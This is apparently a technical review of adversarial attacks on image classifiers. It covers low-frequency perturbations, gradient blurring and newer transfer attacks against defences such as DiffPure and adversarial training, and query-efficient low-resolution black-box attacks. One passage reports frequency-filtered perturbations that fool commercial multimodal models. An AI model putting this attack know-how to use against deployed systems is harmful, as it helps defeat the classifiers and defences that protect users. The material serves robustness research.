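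| Attacker can use | Perturbation needed, ordinary classifier | Perturbation needed, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All coefficients | 1 | 1 |
| Coarsest 18.3% | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| Random 18.3% | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 18.3% from the fine part | 2.91 | 4.52 |

(Each column is relative to the unrestricted attack on the same classifier.)

On the ordinary classifier, the coarse band is the best of the three restricted choices, but an attacker who uses only that band still loses 45%, because the fine weights are small but numerous. After adversarial training, the attacker loses only 13%. An attack that takes the sign of the gradient, or that uses a source network with different fine weights, can easily waste more than that on fine detail.

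Real networks show the pattern this example assumes. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) confined perturbations to small, equal-sized blocks of DCT coefficients and measured the smallest L2 perturbation in each block that changed a network's label. For ImageNet networks, that perturbation was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. Adversarial training made it larger at all frequencies, but most at high ones.

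They also showed that the pattern comes from the data. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image, the networks became vulnerable at high frequencies instead. Every block had the same number of dimensions, so this is independent evidence that the choice of band matters as well as its size.

### Why adversarial training left the low band exposed

Sharma and colleagues found that defended ImageNet networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. They suggest that robustness at low frequencies may be inherently hard to achieve, or that adversarial training may rarely produce low-frequency examples to learn from.

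A lack of low-frequency examples in training cannot be the general explanation. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations produced during adversarial training were almost entirely low-frequency, yet robustness grew most at high frequencies. The explanation may still hold for the ImageNet networks that Sharma and colleagues attacked, because those networks were trained on perturbations computed on other networks, and those perturbations may have contained more fine detail.

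Training can also make networks robust at low frequencies. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, networks trained on perturbations from a single frequency band, including the low band, resisted attacks in that band. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, giving low frequencies more weight during adversarial training raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy, and on ImageNet robustness fell steeply once they had 90% of the weight. Low frequencies carry much of the information about the label, so a network cannot become robust by ignoring them, as it can with fine texture.

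### The exception on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues also ran the low-frequency attack on a strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives untargeted success rates. A band of 32 doesn't restrict the attack's frequencies, because the images are 32 pixels wide.

| Width of the low band | White-box | Transfer from another adversarially trained network |
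|---|---|---|
| 32 | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Here the restriction never helps the attacker, and a narrower band is worse. Perturbations from an ordinary network succeeded on about 14% of images at every width, but this is weak evidence because the target misclassifies 12.9% of clean images.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the result to image size, arguing that a 32-pixel image is too small to contain the range of frequencies found in a large photograph. Several findings count against this explanation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same concentration of vulnerability at low frequencies on MNIST, whose images are even smaller, as on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 itself, vulnerability was spread almost evenly over the spectrum. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* reports that the gradients of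 networks trained on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet kept a similar frequency pattern after the images were shrunk.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, supports the same point. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, split the perturbations for ordinary networks into low- and high-frequency parts. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100.

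The way the target was trained may matter more than the size of its images. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on multi-step attacks of the same kind and budget as those in the test. The ImageNet defences were trained on weaker attacks, which probably left more of the low frequencies unprotected. The ten white-box steps also gave the unrestricted attack time to succeed. On ImageNet, too, restricting the attack to low frequencies had not helped in the white-box setting with ten untargeted steps.

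Sharma and colleagues changed the dataset and the strength of the training together, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations. They also did not test middle, high or random bands on CIFAR-10. The table shows that a low-frequency attack is weaker than an unrestricted one on that dataset, but it might still be stronger than an attack in another band of the same size.

### The gain on the undefended NASNet

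The finding that low frequencies don't help attacks transfer between undefended networks seems to conflict with the 2018 competition entry by Sharma and colleagues. They blurred the gradient and raised the success rate of targeted attacks on NASNet from almost zero to about 30%.

A shortage of steps doesn't explain the gain, because even 1,000 steps without blurring had almost never succeeded.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks explains more. In the 2018 tests, an unblurred untargeted attack from eight source networks fooled NASNet on 92.9% of images, so blurring could have added little. The 2019 conclusion about undefended networks is based on untargeted attacks. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) also reports that low-frequency targeted perturbations transfer better than high-frequency ones, but that comparison doesn't show whether they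 also transfer better than unrestricted ones.

The source networks also differed, since four of the five in the 2018 targeted attack were adversarially trained. The two results therefore don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2019 finding covers transfer from ordinary networks to an ordinary one. An adversarially trained source may share mainly coarse patterns with an ordinary target, while two ordinary networks also share some fine ones. But Jiang and Chen found that blurring reduced transfer from more recent adversarially trained sources to ordinary targets, so this explanation cannot hold for all adversarially trained sources.

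Where the filter is applied probably matters less. Masking the perturbation, as was done in 2019, can leave unused some of the budget that blurring the gradient would use, but the loss can be small. For example, a square wave reduced to its lowest-frequency component keeps 90% of its root-mean-square amplitude.

The most likely reasons for the difference are therefore the targeted goal and the use of mostly adversarially trained source networks. Repeating the 2018 attack with five ordinary source networks would show how much the sources contributed.

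Some evidence that appears to favour high frequencies is also compatible with a benefit from coarse patterns. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and Wang (2025) added random noise to the high frequencies of an image while working out which of the source network's internal features to attack. This improved transfer from Inception v3 to seven other ImageNet models, and disturbing a wider band helped more. The noise affected the choice of features, but the attack could still use any frequency in its perturbation. Averaging over noisy fine detail should favour features that don't depend on that detail.

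### Where adversarial perturbations lie

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that the frequencies in adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 depended on how the network was trained. Perturbations for an ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural photographs do, but were spread over the whole spectrum. Those for an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Many filtering defences rely on the assumption that perturbations are high-frequency, which these results only partly support.

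Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to the images and measured the error rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who searches only the lower frequencies should therefore find adversarial examples easily, so Yin and colleagues did not expect JPEG compression to withstand a determined attack. Their map of error rates for ImageNet covers only waves longer than about seven pixels, so even the outer part of the map, where the network is sensitive, lies inside the low band that Sharma and colleagues used.

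Two studies seem to disagree about ImageNet. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* places the gradients of ordinary networks in the low and middle frequencies. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that perturbation power rises towards high frequencies.

The papers may disagree partly because they measure frequency content differently. Shao and colleagues add up the power of all waves with the same frequency, whatever their direction. There are more such waves at higher frequencies, so even if every wave had equal power, the total would double each time the frequency doubled. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* instead shows the strength of each coefficient separately. As in the linear example, individual coarse components can be stronger than individual fine ones while the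 fine ones contribute more in total.

The network's design also matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. They passed adversarial and clean images through low-pass filters that gradually let in higher frequencies.

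With only the lowest frequencies, the convolutional networks did about equally badly on clean and adversarial images. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so most of the attack's effect came from the middle and high frequencies. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks were also vulnerable mainly at low and middle frequencies. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, likewise found that transformers rely more on low frequencies than convolutional networks do.

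Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Their experiment shows which part of an unrestricted perturbation does the damage. It doesn't support their conclusion for an attacker who knows about the filter, because that attacker could build a different perturbation from low frequencies alone.

Recent models can be vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, with white-box attacks at 8/255. An attack restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, and attacks restricted to high frequencies were also highly effective. The spectrum of a perturbation therefore shows which frequencies were most useful to that attack, but other frequencies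 may work nearly as well.

### Smooth perturbations are easier to see

With the same budget, the low-frequency attacks were more visible than the unrestricted ones. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see the perturbations when the band was 128 or narrower, although the subject of the picture remained recognisable. They judged the unrestricted perturbations invisible even at 32/255.

That second judgement may be too generous. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and attacked images side by side and rated ordinary iterative perturbations clearly more noticeable at 16/255 and 32/255 than at 8/255 or below.

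People may miss more alterations when they have no original for comparison. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked viewers to find altered images in a set that was half clean. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

In a second test, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% from each of two others. Because all 40 images had been attacked, these percentages measure how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them. The results still show that perturbations with the same L∞ budget can differ greatly in visibility.

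*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* describes low-frequency perturbations as imperceptible on larger images. This is compatible with what Sharma and colleagues observed, because the paper's ImageNet budget was 4/255, a quarter of theirs.

The L∞ budget limits how much each pixel changes, but not the pattern that neighbouring changes form. A smooth attack at 16/255 is easier to notice than a rough one, so comparing them at that budget favours the smooth attack if the attacker also needs to avoid notice. A fairer test would lower the smooth attack's budget until viewers noticed both equally often. Sharma and colleagues did not run such a test, and it might show smaller gains against defended networks.

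### Using only low frequencies is not a defence

Because smooth perturbations are visible, Sharma and colleagues suggested a defence that would take less computation than adversarial training. A network that relied only on low frequencies might resist invisible perturbations, since an attacker would have to use visible ones to fool it.

Huang and colleagues tested a network of this kind, a ResNet-18 trained on small CIFAR-10 images with the higher frequencies removed. It classified 92.0% of unfiltered clean images correctly, but only 0.05% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. An adversarially trained network classified 82.0% correctly without the attack and 51.7% under it. Both networks relied mainly on low frequencies, so that reliance alone cannot explain why the adversarially trained network was more robust. However, some perturbations at 8/255 may be visible on such small images, so this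 result does not fully rule out the suggestion.

The benefit also varies with the data. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) found that robust accuracy under the same frequency constraint during training could differ by up to 41 percentage points between datasets.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet. They scrambled the positions of the waves outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, which pushed the networks to rely on that band. Favouring low frequencies made the networks slightly more robust at best, while favouring a middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, made them less robust.

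Shao and colleagues also studied networks trained to match human brain activity. Across these networks and their controls, the share of perturbation power in the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. Surprisingly, training networks directly to rely on this band did not reproduce the gain. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a side effect of whatever makes the brain-matched networks more robust.

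## Which classifiers does gradient blurring work against today?

The 2018 and 2019 experiments that made gradient blurring popular were mostly run against adversarially trained networks or defences built on them. Attackers now also face vision transformers and defences that use a diffusion model to clean images. Recent tests show that blurring the gradient still helps against several defences but weakens the attack on many undefended classifiers.

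### The same attack with and without the blur

The broadest test is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images on a ResNet-50 source model, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on twelve other classifiers. Three are undefended convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four are undefended transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five each have a different defence: adversarial training, the guided denoiser, randomized smoothing (the majority vote over noisy copies), and two more methods that clean the image first. These two are the neural representation purifier (NRP), a cleaning network trained without labels, and DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures from noise.

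The table compares MI-FGSM with its gradient-blurring version, which the benchmark calls TIM, for translation-invariant method. The figures are untargeted success rates.

| Target | MI-FGSM | TIM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 46.9% |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 38.9% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 23.2% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 19.0% |
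| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Guided denoiser | 17.9% | 25.4% |
| Randomized smoothing | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 32.3% |
| Average, including the source | 38.3% | 38.8% |

Blurring the gradient raises the attack's success rate by an average of about 6 points against defences and lowers it by about 3 points against undefended targets. The two effects happen to cancel in the overall average for this list of models.

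The measured effect of gradient blurring depends on which classifiers are tested. In 2019, Dong and colleagues tested only defences, and blurring roughly doubled the average success rate of plain MI-FGSM. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, tested only undefended classifiers, and blurring lowered the average success rate from 63.7% to 53.5%.

The benchmark's success rates count every wrong label, including those the classifier would have given without an attack. I-FGSM, which transfers worst of the gradient-based attacks, has a success rate of 26.2% against randomized smoothing and 39.7% against the adversarially trained network, and much of that is probably ordinary error. After subtracting I-FGSM's rates, blurring raises the effect of the attack it is added to from 1.2 points to 6.3 against randomized smoothing, which is proportionally a bigger change than the table shows. Against the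 adversarially trained network, the effect rises only from 0.9 points to 2.0, and with 1,000 images a difference of about a point may be chance.

### Why the defences respond differently

Gradient blurring makes three of the five defences clearly easier to fool. DiffPure and randomized smoothing add random noise, which masks a perturbation that changes from pixel to pixel but largely averages out over one that varies gradually across the image. The guided denoiser was trained to remove perturbations made by ordinary attacks, so it probably removes smoother ones less well.

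Blurring adds little against NRP, unlike the other cleaning defences. MI-FGSM already fools NRP on 58.5% of images without blurring, so NRP seems to leave much of the unblurred perturbation in place, which gives blurring little room to help. JPEG compression behaved the same way in the 2019 experiments.

Blurring made little difference against the adversarially trained network in the benchmark, whereas in 2019 it gained up to 32 points against networks of that kind. The training of those earlier networks gave only weak protection, but the one in the benchmark is much harder to fool. None of the gradient-based attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against it, even those that fooled most of the undefended targets.

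PI-FGSM, the patch-wise attack, is a second smoothing attack in the benchmark and shows a similar pattern. It takes large steps, and when the change to a pixel exceeds the budget, it passes the excess to the surrounding pixels through a kernel. Its success rate was 38.3% on DiffPure and 35.3% on the guided denoiser, well above MI-FGSM, but only 20.6% on Swin and 16.9% on PiT. It also beat MI-FGSM on convolutional networks, though, by 17 points on VGG-16 and 20 on Inception v3. Spreading the perturbation over neighbouring pixels therefore doesn't have to lower the success rate on these networks.

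### Transformers do not all behave alike

A common account says that convolutional networks rely on local texture and transformers on larger shapes. Tianyi Wang and colleagues measured something related. In the gradient of a ResNet-50, the high frequencies carried 1.75 times as much energy as the low ones, whereas in that of a ViT-B/16 the ratio was only 0.88. In other words, fine detail made up about 64% of the energy in the first gradient and 47% in the second. (The exact figures depend on where one draws the line between high and low.)

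The paper's own comparison, on 5,000 images with a ResNet-50 as the source, doesn't show that blurring the gradient improves transfer. If this difference in spectrum were the main obstacle, blurring should help, because it should make the ResNet-50's gradient more like a transformer's.

| Target | MI-FGSM | With gradient blurring |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.2% | 72.3% |
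| VGG-19 | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Swin-T | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| Mixer-B | 37.2% | 34.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.3% | 29.3% |

(Mixer-B is neither convolutional nor a transformer. It cuts the image into patches, as a transformer does, but combines them with fixed learned weights.)

The largest loss, 15 points, is on ResNet-101, the target most like the source. This fits the idea that blurring removes detail specific to the source network, since a similar network presumably responds to much of the same detail. But Swin loses almost as much, and ViT-B/16 loses nothing. The benchmark shows the same difference between Swin and ViT.

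Patch size may be part of the reason. ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B cut the image into patches 16 pixels wide, while Swin starts with patches four pixels wide and at first compares only patches within a small window, so its early processing is more like a convolutional network's. PiT doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also starts with large patches, yet the attack still lost 6 points against it in the benchmark. The attack may also have had less success to lose on ViT, which the unblurred version fooled least often of the undefended targets in both studies.

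The energy ratio can't settle this, because it measures the strength of each frequency band in a gradient, not whether two networks' gradients point the same way within that band. Two networks can both have mostly coarse gradients and still be vulnerable to different coarse patterns.

The convolutional targets also lose more here than in the benchmark, where VGG-16 didn't change. The two studies used different images and possibly different versions of the networks. Wang and colleagues warn that newer published weights for the ResNet family come from stronger training and are harder to fool, so results with old and new weights are not comparable.

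### How blurring compares with newer attacks

The benchmark groups TIM with 18 other attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient, and TIM has the lowest average of the 19. On DiffPure alone it ranks tenth, ahead of some attacks that are far stronger overall. One of these, the structure-invariant attack (SIA), changes different blocks of the image in different ways and averages 71.1%, but it reaches only 27.8% on DiffPure. Random resizing and padding has almost the opposite strengths to blurring, with 45.3% on Swin and 19.9% on DiffPure.

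The best entry, OPS, averages 91.2%. It comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and is designed to find a perturbation that works across many random image transformations and small random changes to the image. It reached 96.3% on Swin and 88.9% on DiffPure, and fell below 88% only on the adversarially trained network (60.9%) and randomized smoothing (69.4%).

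That strength takes a lot of computation. A 2026 variant of OPS, described in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, computes one gradient for every pairing of a transformation with a random change, plus one for the unchanged image. Ten of each would require 101 backward passes per step, while gradient blurring needs one. Yu Guo and colleagues say that OPS needs less computation than earlier attacks and succeeds more often, but the benchmark's tables give no running times. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report them.

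Changing the source network can work even better against some defences. The distribution-relevant attack fine-tunes the source network before computing any perturbations. It averages 86.4%, which is lower than OPS, but it does better than OPS against randomized smoothing (85.7%) and the adversarially trained network (70.8%).

The benchmark tests each attack alone, but attackers often combine the blur with other methods. It also leaves TIM out of its targeted tests, so we can't tell from it whether the large targeted gains of 2018 would recur on current models. Targeted attacks remain much harder. Of the nine input-transformation attacks tested there, all but OPS succeeded less than 3% of the time against DiffPure, NRP, randomized smoothing and the adversarially trained network. OPS reached 36% to 49% on these four.

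### Averaging over a pyramid of smaller images

Several newer attacks keep part of the fine detail that TIM throws away. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, do this with a set of blurred and shrunken copies, which they call a segmented Gaussian pyramid. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Blur the image along both axes with the weights [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16.
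2. Make three smaller copies by keeping every second row and column, every second row only, and every second column only.
3. Take the copy that is half-size in both directions and repeat the first two steps on it, which gives three more.
4. Enlarge the six copies to the original size and compute the gradient for each one and for the unchanged image.
5. Average the seven gradients and use the result in MI-FGSM.

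By the transpose rule, backpropagation through the blur filters six of the seven gradients before they reach the pixels. The blur removes any pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, so such a pattern in the average can come only from the seventh gradient, at one-seventh of its strength. The pyramid also computes these six gradients at blurred images, while TIM computes the gradient at the sharp image and then blurs it.

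With Inception v3 as the source model, the pyramid attack succeeded 32.8% of the time on average against seven defences, compared with 17.0% for TIM. The pyramid attack computes seven gradients per step instead of one, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because an attack that averages over five copies of the image with rescaled pixel values reached only 22.9%. Blurring the pyramid attack's averaged gradient raised its success rate to 37.8%, with gains against all seven defences, so the partly smoothed gradients still contained fine detail that hurt transfer.

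The seven defences were three adversarially trained networks and four preprocessing defences, the kinds of target on which blurring helped in 2019. Zihong Guo and colleagues tested no undefended networks or transformers, so their results don't show whether keeping one unfiltered gradient avoids TIM's losses on those models. Members of the same group have also strengthened the attack by augmenting high frequencies instead of suppressing them, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

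### Moving and mixing the image

In *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhou, Li and colleagues average over images that they have actually shrunk and moved, whereas TIM only approximates the effect of moving them. Liu and Wang (2025) find in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* that perturbations often have poor translation invariance, which is some reason to prefer real shifts.

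The attack, called spatial invariance diversity (SID), makes 20 altered copies of the image at every step. To make each copy, it divides the image into four blocks, each with a 50% chance of being mixed with a small copy of the whole image. The mixture is either a plain average or a combination of the block's low frequencies and the small copy's high frequencies. SID then shrinks the result to between 90% and 99.5% of its original width and adds padding to place it in a random position. It may also flip the image or some of its blocks.

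The filtering here acts on the image, not the gradient. Replacing a block's high frequencies changes its texture but keeps its overall appearance, so averaging over many such copies should favour perturbations that don't depend on one particular texture.

Zhou and colleagues also ran SID with gradient blurring added, using a kernel seven pixels wide and Inception v3 as the source model. This is a useful test of the blur because the rest of the attack stays the same.

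| Target | SID | SID with gradient blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.0% | 87.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 95.7% | 92.4% |
| ViT-B | 58.1% | 64.3% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3, first version | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3, second version | 73.6% | 81.7% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 52.8% | 70.1% |

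Blurring again makes the attack a few points worse on ordinary convolutional networks and improves it by more than that on adversarially trained ones. On ViT-B it improves the attack by 6 points, whereas the other two studies found no real change. So a blurred attack can work well against a transformer, depending on the transformer and the rest of the attack.

Whether to blur mattered less when Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbation on four source networks together. Blurring lowered the success rate on ResNet-152 from 99.0% to 98.0% and still raised it from 86.1% to 93.9% on the hardest adversarially trained network. An attacker with several source networks and a strong base attack can apparently add the blur with little loss of success, at least on targets like these.

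### Splitting the gradient in two

Season, the method that gives its paper its name, keeps both the coarse and the fine part of the gradient but handles them separately. If K is a Gaussian kernel and g the gradient, the two parts are

$$g^L = K * g, \qquad g^H = g - g^L$$

The kernel is only five pixels wide, with σ = 1. Along one axis, it keeps about 75% of a wave with an eight-pixel period in the coarse part, whereas a 15-pixel TIM kernel with σ = 2.3 would keep about 19%.

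Season scales the two parts to similar strength and gives each its own momentum and its own sign step. It weakens the fine part by 30% everywhere except in the 15% of pixels where the source's gradient on the clean image is smallest, which are mostly background. If δᴸ and δᴴ are the coarse and fine perturbations built up so far, it then removes from the fine one whatever overlaps with the coarse one:

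$$\hat\delta^H = \delta^H - \frac{\delta^H \cdot \delta^L}{\|\delta^L\|_2^2}\,\delta^L$$

The attack adds the two together and clips the sum to the budget.

The blur [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] splits the four-pixel classifier's weights, w = (3, −1, 1, −3), into a coarse part, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and a fine part, (2.5, −1.5, 1.5, −2.5). The signs of the two parts are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). These sign vectors are already at right angles, so the projection doesn't change them. Their sum, scaled to the budget, is ε(1, 0, 0, −1).

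| Attacker subtracts | Damage to the plain classifier | Damage to the blurred classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ε · sign(w) | 8ε | 0 |
| ε · sign(Aw) | 4ε | 2ε |
| The split step, without the background mask | 6ε | ε |

The split step does less damage to each classifier than the attack designed for that classifier, but it works on both, so it suits an attacker who doesn't know which one the target resembles.

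In tests on part of the image set, splitting MI-FGSM's gradient without the mask or the projection raised the attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% and left it almost unchanged on ResNet-101. The full method reached 35.1% on ViT-B/16 and raised the rate on ResNet-101 from 89.5% to 93.2%.

Adding Season to the blurred attack also raised its average from 53.5%, the lowest of the eight attacks Season was added to, to 69.0%. Most of that gain probably comes from undoing much of the blur. Blurring leaves the fine part of the gradient faint, but rescaling it and taking its sign bring it back to full strength. Season reached nearly the same average, 67.8%, when added to unblurred MI-FGSM.

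With other source networks (DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, MobileNet-v2 and VGG-19), Season changed the average success rate by only −0.6 to +3.6 points. All of Season's targets were undefended, so nobody yet knows whether it keeps TIM's advantage against DiffPure or randomized smoothing.

### Choosing a filter for a given target

An attacker who knows what kind of classifier to expect can decide whether to use a wide blur. It is likely to help against a defence that adds noise, the guided denoiser, or a network with weak adversarial training, but unlikely to help against an undefended convolutional network or Swin. Results for ViT range from no effect to a moderate gain, and the blur makes little difference against strong adversarial training.

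The effect of blurring also depends on the source model. Jiang and Chen found that blurring weakens the attack when the source is adversarially trained. Transformer sources may also benefit less than convolutional ones, because their gradients contain less fine detail to remove. Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. With four convolutional sources, gradient blurring beat random resizing in nine of twelve tests against adversarially trained targets. With ViT-B as the source, it did better in only one of three tests and trailed by 8 and 10 points in the other two. They didn't report results for ViT-B without either technique, so the gap may mean that random resizing helped more with ViT-B, not that blurring helped less.

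Results in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a mild filter can still help when the source models are transformers. The paper attacks multimodal models, which answer in text about pictures, using targeted perturbations computed on three CLIP image encoders, all of them transformers. At each step, the attack multiplies the gradient's DCT coefficients by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for a uniform change to 1 for the finest pattern. On the paper's 224-pixel images, this keeps about 75% of a wave that repeats every eight pixels along one axis and 16% of one that alternates from pixel to pixel, so it is far gentler than a 15-pixel kernel. This gradual reduction worked better than a sharp cutoff.

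Adding the filter raised the success rate from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the source gradients already matched Gemini's image processing fairly well. The companies don't publish how these models process images, so an attacker could not have predicted which one would respond differently and would have to try the attack with and without the filter.

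## How does searching at low resolution reduce the queries an attacker needs?

Gradient blurring requires a source model to supply the gradient. An attacker without a good one can use a query attack, which tries different changes to the pixels to find out which ones help. Each trial is a query, which may cost money or attract attention. A small image has fewer directions to try, so many query attacks search for a change on a coarse grid and then enlarge it to full size.

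### The cost of estimating a gradient by trial

If the target returns scores, the attacker can compute the loss J for any submitted image. Moving a small distance δ in a direction v and comparing the losses shows how steeply the loss rises that way:

$$v \cdot \nabla_x J(x, y) \;\approx\; \frac{J(x + \delta v, y) - J(x, y)}{\delta}$$

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) point out in *Prior Convictions* that measuring every entry of the gradient by finite differences takes 268,204 queries for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. An iterated attack needs many gradients. Searching at low resolution reduces the number of values to measure. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while a 28 by 28 colour grid has 2,352, which is 64 times fewer.

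A rough estimate is often enough. When Ilyas and colleagues gave FGSM the right sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images at a budget of 0.05, about 13/255. An attacker can therefore stop well short of measuring every entry. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a common method, submits B noisy copies of the image and weights each noise pattern ηᵢ by the loss it produces:

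$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{B} J(x + \eta_i, y)\, \eta_i$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise. The estimate leans towards the noise patterns that raise the loss the most. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this method is close to the best an attacker can do without knowing anything about the gradient in advance. But attackers do know in advance that neighbouring entries of an image gradient tend to be similar.

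### A label-only estimator, step by step

Many systems return only the winning label. Small changes to an image then usually produce no change in the answer, so the attacker has to work at the decision boundary, where the label is about to switch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, start from an image that already has the attacker's chosen label and move it towards the picture it should resemble:

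1. Search along the line between the two images for the point where the chosen label is about to disappear.
2. Draw a random colour grid of 56 by 56 values, enlarge it to 224 by 224 by bilinear interpolation, and call the result u.
3. Submit the boundary image plus a small multiple of u. Record φ = +1 if the target still gives the chosen label and −1 if it does not.
4. Repeat the previous two steps B times and average the patterns, with each sign set by the answer.
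5. Step along the average, deeper into the region with the chosen label, and return to step 1.

The estimate in step 4 is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

and the attack uses B = 100. Since every u is smooth, so is the estimate.

Li and colleagues also derive its accuracy. Let d be the number of values in the full image, n the number in the coarse grid, and ρ the length of the gradient's coarse part divided by its full length. For small steps and random patterns at right angles to each other, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is

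$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{B/n}$$

where c lies between 0.64 and 1 and is about 0.8 for large n. Searching all 150,528 values gives a similarity of about 0.02. On the 56-pixel grid, which has a sixteenth as many values, Li and colleagues measured ρ = 0.5, and the similarity doubles to about 0.04. (They report 0.06, but their formula gives at most 0.052.) Since accuracy grows with the square root of B, doubling it without the grid would take four times as many queries.

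### When the restriction costs more than it saves

The formula gives a simple condition. Ignoring small differences in c, the coarse grid helps only if

$$\rho^2 > \frac{n}{d}$$

Searching on the grid reduces queries only if the grid captures a larger share of the gradient's squared length than its share of the dimensions. A random subspace with n of the d dimensions captures about n/d of the squared length, so it saves no queries. This fits the earlier finding that low frequencies matter, not dimension alone.

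The four-pixel classifier with weights (3, −1, 1, −3) fails the condition. A two-pixel grid enlarged by copying has half the dimensions but captures only the (1, 1, −1, −1) part of the weights, which has a fifth of their squared length. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy is proportional to n/ρ², so the attacker would need 2.5 times as many queries with the grid as without it. The grid completely captures the weights of the blurred version, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), so it halves the number of queries needed there.

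Shrinking the grid further lowers both n and ρ. In this table, the captured length for the 56-pixel grid was measured, and the values for the three smaller grids are invented.

| Grid width | Break-even ρ | Captured ρ | Queries relative to full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 56 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 28 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 14 | 0.063 | 0.12 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.03 | 109% |

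The similarity can never exceed ρ, however many queries the attacker makes. An attacker who can make many queries may therefore do better with a finer grid.

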